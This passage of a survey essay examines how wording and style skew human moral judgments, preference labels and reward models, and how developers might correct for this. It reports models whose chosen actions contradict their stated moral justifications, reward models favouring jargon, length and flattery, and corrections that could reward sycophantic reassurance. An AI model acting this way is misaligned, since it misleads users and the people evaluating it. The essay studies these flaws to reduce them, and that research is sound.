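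The usual reply is that mathematics has proofs and ethics does not. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) say in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* that moral dilemmas have no ground truth, so they use human preferences as the reference. A developer who rejected human verdicts would have to rely on a moral theory, and people disagree about moral theories too.

The reply is right that tests need human judgments, but a test doesn't have to rely on one verdict about one wording. As the previous section explained, inconsistent verdicts on equivalent descriptions can reveal a mistake even when the right answer is unknown. The paired test uses these inconsistencies as evidence. It still compares the model with human judgments, but treats them as less authoritative where wording changes them.

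Kilov and colleagues propose testing the parts of moral reasoning separately. A model has to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information it would need. In their first experiment, 590 people compared six models' answers to 12 published cases with answers by non-experts. Every model did at least as well as the non-experts on all five tasks. The second experiment used new cases that mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant ones. Tests with published cases may overstate how well models reason, because the writer has already removed most of the irrelevant details.

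Wording can affect this method too, because the assessors chose between written answers and may have preferred the more polished ones. A model may also give good reasons and then not act on them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues analysed more than 600 responses from 13 models and found that some models systematically chose actions that didn't fit their stated justifications. They suspect that training taught the models to sound morally mature. A tester could partly guard against this by changing irrelevant details and checking that the model still names the same relevant facts and makes the same choice.

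### Scoring against the spread of judgments

A majority label doesn't show how many people disagreed. If 60% of people find an act acceptable, a model that always calls it acceptable is scored as fully correct, although it misses the view of the other 40%. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, instead measured the difference between the share of people who find an act acceptable and the share of a model's answers that call it acceptable. In this example, the difference would be 40 percentage points.

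They applied the measure to ten models and 1,618 dilemmas from Am I the Asshole, with an average of 32 human judgments each. The best individual models were off by about 25 points on average, and a mixture of answers from different models was off by 22. The models came close when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, the best individual models were off by about 34 points, often because they kept giving the same verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in the Moral Machine, where larger models share the average human preferences but apply them almost without exception.

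Scoring a model against the spread of human judgments, instead of the majority label, gives it a smaller penalty for ignoring wording. Suppose a change in wording raises approval of an act from 45% to 55%. The majority label flips to approval, so a model that still disapproves is marked wrong. Scored against the spread, a model that approves 45% of the time is off by only ten points.

The copying model still scores better, and by a wide margin when the wording effect is large. In the disease problem, a model that reproduced both human figures for the sure option (72% and 22%) would score perfectly, while one that chose it 47% of the time under both wordings would be off by 25 points each time. A developer would therefore need to report the shifts between wordings as well as the distance from the human spread.

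Differences in wording may also have affected Russo and colleagues' results. People judged the original Reddit posts, but the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to remove the forum's style and make memorised answers less likely. Readers of the two versions largely agreed on the basic facts. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, retelling posts without the forum's language changed about a quarter of the models' verdicts. Some of the measured gap between people and models could therefore come from the rewriting. Researchers could measure how much by having a new group of people judge the rewritten posts.

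## Collecting labels that depend less on wording

Developers can try to limit the influence of wording when they collect labels or when they train a reward model on them. Acting during collection has an advantage, because developers who correct for wording later have to guess which part of a label came from it. However, researchers have tested the later corrections far more often.

### Several wordings or one style

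The paired design from the previous section, in which different people judge two wordings of each case, also works for collecting training labels. With ten raters per wording and evenly split opinion, the gap between the two wordings of a single case has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, too large to show whether that label depends on the wording. Averaging the gap over 500 cases reduces the standard error to about one point, so the developer can detect a template's bias. The method cannot detect the effect of a phrase that appears in both wordings.

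Rewording thousands of texts usually requires a language model, which may change their meaning. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o revise weak prompts against written criteria, such as clarity and completeness, before collecting answers to them. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the revised prompts kept the original intent. Some changes were to be expected because the aim was to repair vague prompts. But if rewording changed the meaning of one moral case in nine, those changes could easily hide a small effect of wording, so people would need to check the new versions.

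Developers can also rewrite both answers in a preference pair into one style before anyone rates them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of AI judges, describes a strict procedure in which a language model answers a question in its own style, then writes two new answers in that style that must be identical except for their essential claims. This suits questions with short answers, but moral advice gives reasons throughout, so two answers that recommend different things can't share most of their sentences.

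*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested a looser version, again with AI judges, which tend to favour answers from their own model. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an attractive style, two models' self-preference scores fell to 1.4% and 7.2%. When it used a humorous style instead, they fell to 1.2% and 5.9%. The remaining preference may come from the answers' content.

A reward model trained only on answers rewritten in a uniform style can't learn from the labels to ignore style, and it may keep style preferences from the language model it was built on. Attaching the labels to the original answers would not fully solve this, because polish would still predict the label if the systems with better reasons also write more polished prose.

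Letting raters work in their native language avoids the foreign-language effect, but the gain may be tiny for everyday questions, and translating the answers could change their tone.

### Separate scores and written criteria

A rater who gives a single overall score has to decide how much courtesy should count. If raters score content and manner separately, the developer can choose the weights openly and give manner no weight when the question is whether an answer is morally right.

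It is less clear that raters can judge content and style separately. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) asked people separately which text they preferred for its content, its style and its copy-editing. Agreement scores were 0.779 for content, 0.641 for style and 0.400 for copy-editing. However, the annotators often chose "both", and in one round the three annotators gave decisive answers for only 91, 35 and 43 of 396 items. Hosking's raters also reported extra factual errors in answers that were merely irrelevant. If different people scored content and style, one score could not directly affect the other, but the people scoring content would still see the style.

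Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of written criteria in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs, with increasing amounts of help. The researchers then added each set to the same starting data and trained a reward model.

| Help for the annotators | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No added set (starting data only) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 |
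| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Full written protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

A language model drafted the notes, which included guidance on how to judge each pair. Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the extra 0.7 points from the notes may be mostly chance. The full protocol made a larger difference, but it required annotators to check facts with a search engine, which helps less with moral questions.

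The finished reward model is much less sensitive to style than its predecessor. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is presented more elaborately, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor. It was still more accurate on the easy part (97.0%), where style favours the correct answer, than on the hard part. Liu and colleagues trained it on 26 million pairs, most of which AI systems had selected, so the written criteria may account for only a small part of the improvement.

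### More time to think

Developers might hope that raters who think harder will not be swayed by wording. Psychologists have mostly tested instead whether deliberation makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 68 studies of this question, with 14,003 participants. Some studies encouraged deliberation with instructions or a delay, while others hindered it with time limits, memory tasks, stress or lack of sleep.

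More thought raised support for the sacrifice by g = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), which would turn an even split into about 53 to 47, but the effect was not statistically significant. Correcting for missing studies reduced it to −0.02. In personal dilemmas alone, the effect was 0.03. In studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked, it averaged 0.11, which was significantly different from zero but not from the effect in the other studies.

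Giving raters more time is therefore unlikely to bring them all to the same side of such dilemmas. Results varied more than chance would predict, so thinking may move different groups in opposite directions. The meta-analysis did not measure whether deliberation weakens framing effects. In *Fallible but improvable*, which is more relevant to that question, seeing equivalent cases side by side reduced inconsistency more than reconsidering them separately.

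Thinking about reasons does not necessarily favour the sacrifice either. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* reports an experiment with 1,686 people in which mental load made participants less likely to give reasons for a judgment but did not change the judgments. A developer who gives raters more time may therefore collect more reasons but the same verdicts.

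### Training on altered copies

If the labels already favour a surface feature, a developer can add examples in which the feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features in their rewriting experiment:

1. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, such as jargon.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it.
3. They added a new pair in which the originally chosen answer beat the rewritten one.
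4. They trained the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature, including some ordinary chatbot conversations for jargon and lists.

Suppose the chosen answer is one point better in substance than the rewritten answer, but the reward model adds 1.5 points for the rewritten answer's jargon. The rewritten answer then leads by half a point. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the chosen answer has a 38% chance of winning, and the penalty for the pair is 0.97. If training reduces the value of jargon to zero, the chance rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. If the model instead subtracts 1.5 points for jargon, the penalty falls to 0.08. Because the penalty keeps falling as the value of jargon drops below zero, too much training can teach a reward model to mark down a technical term that the reader needs.

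The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after training. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which the reward models and the human majority chose differently.

| Feature | Models' preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
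| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general benchmark barely changed. The models now chose the version with more jargon about 22% of the time, close to the rate for people. They still chose the longer version about 45% of the time, more often than people did.

Lists and flattery needed no such correction, because the models had not favoured them more than people did. Disagreement on both seems to have risen, although the changes are within the margin of error. A developer should therefore measure how much people like a feature before training a reward model to penalise it.

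Labeling some pairs of answers as ties can help avoid overcorrection, because the penalty for a tied pair is lowest when the reward model gives both answers the same reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the model learns not to reward bullet points in an irrelevant answer. It could still reward them in an answer that is relevant but wrong. The method also adds pairs that differ mainly in one real quality, so that the model learns which qualities to reward.

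All these methods depend on good copies. *DynaCF* (2026) makes them with fixed rules, which are more predictable than a language model's edits but suit only features that a rule can change. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) has one model write the altered answer and another compare the pair in both orders. It discards the pair if repeated attempts fail this check. The second model is itself an AI judge, though, so it could miss some changes.

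Deleting the biased pairs is simpler, but it may not work. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added false preferences for bold text to 0.7% of the training pairs and for lists to 1.4%. A standard reward model then chose bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. The answers in each bold pair were otherwise identical, so the model could fit those labels only by rewarding bold text. Filtering out format-biased pairs reduced the bias but substantially lowered performance on a general benchmark. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) instead balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. In one of its datasets, rewards still correlated strongly with length.

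### Splitting the reward

Developers can also have a reward model give separate scores for style and content, then discard the style score. *ODIN* (2024), an early version, did this for length. Its reward model gives each answer a quality score Q and a length score L, and their sum has to predict the raters' choices. Training also minimises

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length.

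This moves whatever can be predicted from length out of Q and into L. A further penalty keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal signals. The developer then trains the language model on Q alone.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on the test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy was still 82.4% when raters chose the longer answer and 45.4% when they chose the shorter one. Since raters chose the longer answer in 66% of test pairs, these accuracies mean that Q chose it in about 73%, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation is measured across answers to many prompts, so it can be near zero even if longer answers still tend to score higher than shorter answers to the same prompt.

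Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a later correction for length on five reward models. Across all answers, it reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models scored shorter answers higher on one benchmark, and for three of them this bias was larger than their original length bias in either direction. On mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher.

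Later methods cover more features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the information inside a reward model into a part that should affect the reward and a part that should not, and reports less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five stylistic biases when the model scores an answer. *SteerRM*, by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), uses sparse autoencoders to find and suppress internal features that respond to style, also without retraining. It raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

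### Losing quality along with style

Statistically correcting a score for a feature such as length removes everything that feature predicts, including real quality. If length and useful detail correlate at 0.6, correcting for length also removes 36% of the variation in detail (0.6²). At 0.9, it removes 81%. Advice that considers both sides of a family quarrel needs more words than advice that considers one, so a score fully corrected for length may undervalue it.

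In one extreme case, Yang and colleagues used an ODIN-style split on the EmoPrefer labels, and the content score predicted the raters' choices about as well as guessing. They recommend collecting better data instead, with several raters per pair, answers of similar length, and a balance of wins between any two AI systems being compared. Balancing the wins prevents a reward model from succeeding by recognising which system wrote an answer, but it also hides any real difference in quality between the systems.

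Correcting for one feature can also lead training to exploit another, as in the length-penalty experiment described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 AI responses to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other users. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favor telling people that they had behaved well. In the length-penalty experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

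Some corrections seem to avoid these drawbacks. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled one model's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. An adjusted reward kept the length at 1,178 tokens while raising the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8. One cannot tell from that score whether the model became more confident or more flattering.

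Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough evidence to certify that it worked. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes real quality. To tell these apart, a developer has to use the corrected reward to select or train answers, then measure the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of those answers.

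### Written principles instead of labels

A developer could replace many of the human labels with a short list of principles and have an AI judge apply them to each pair of answers. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, constitutional AI, in 2022. People can read and debate twenty principles but not 100,000 labels, and a tired rater's dislike of a blunt tone no longer enters the data directly.

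Wording still matters when people draft the principles. "Protect users from harmful advice" and "withhold advice that could harm users" describe much the same rule, but drafters may approve the first more readily. Any bias from the phrase they choose then carries into every label. The developer can easily test for this by writing each principle in several ways, having the judge relabel the same pairs, and counting how many labels change. With human raters, the same test would mean paying for every label again.

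The AI judge adds its own biases, such as the preference for flattery described earlier. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest caution about removing people altogether. Filtering the preference pairs with AI systems alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI systems similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points to the AI-only result. Although the judges were older models and the benchmarks mostly measured general quality, a small set of careful human labels may be worth keeping as a guide.

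Wording also affects how people judge a model after it has been trained on principles. Reviewers read its answers to decide whether the principles produced what people wanted, and they may miss an error in a confident answer, just as raters may. They therefore need the same precautions as raters, including answers in more than one style and facts they can verify.
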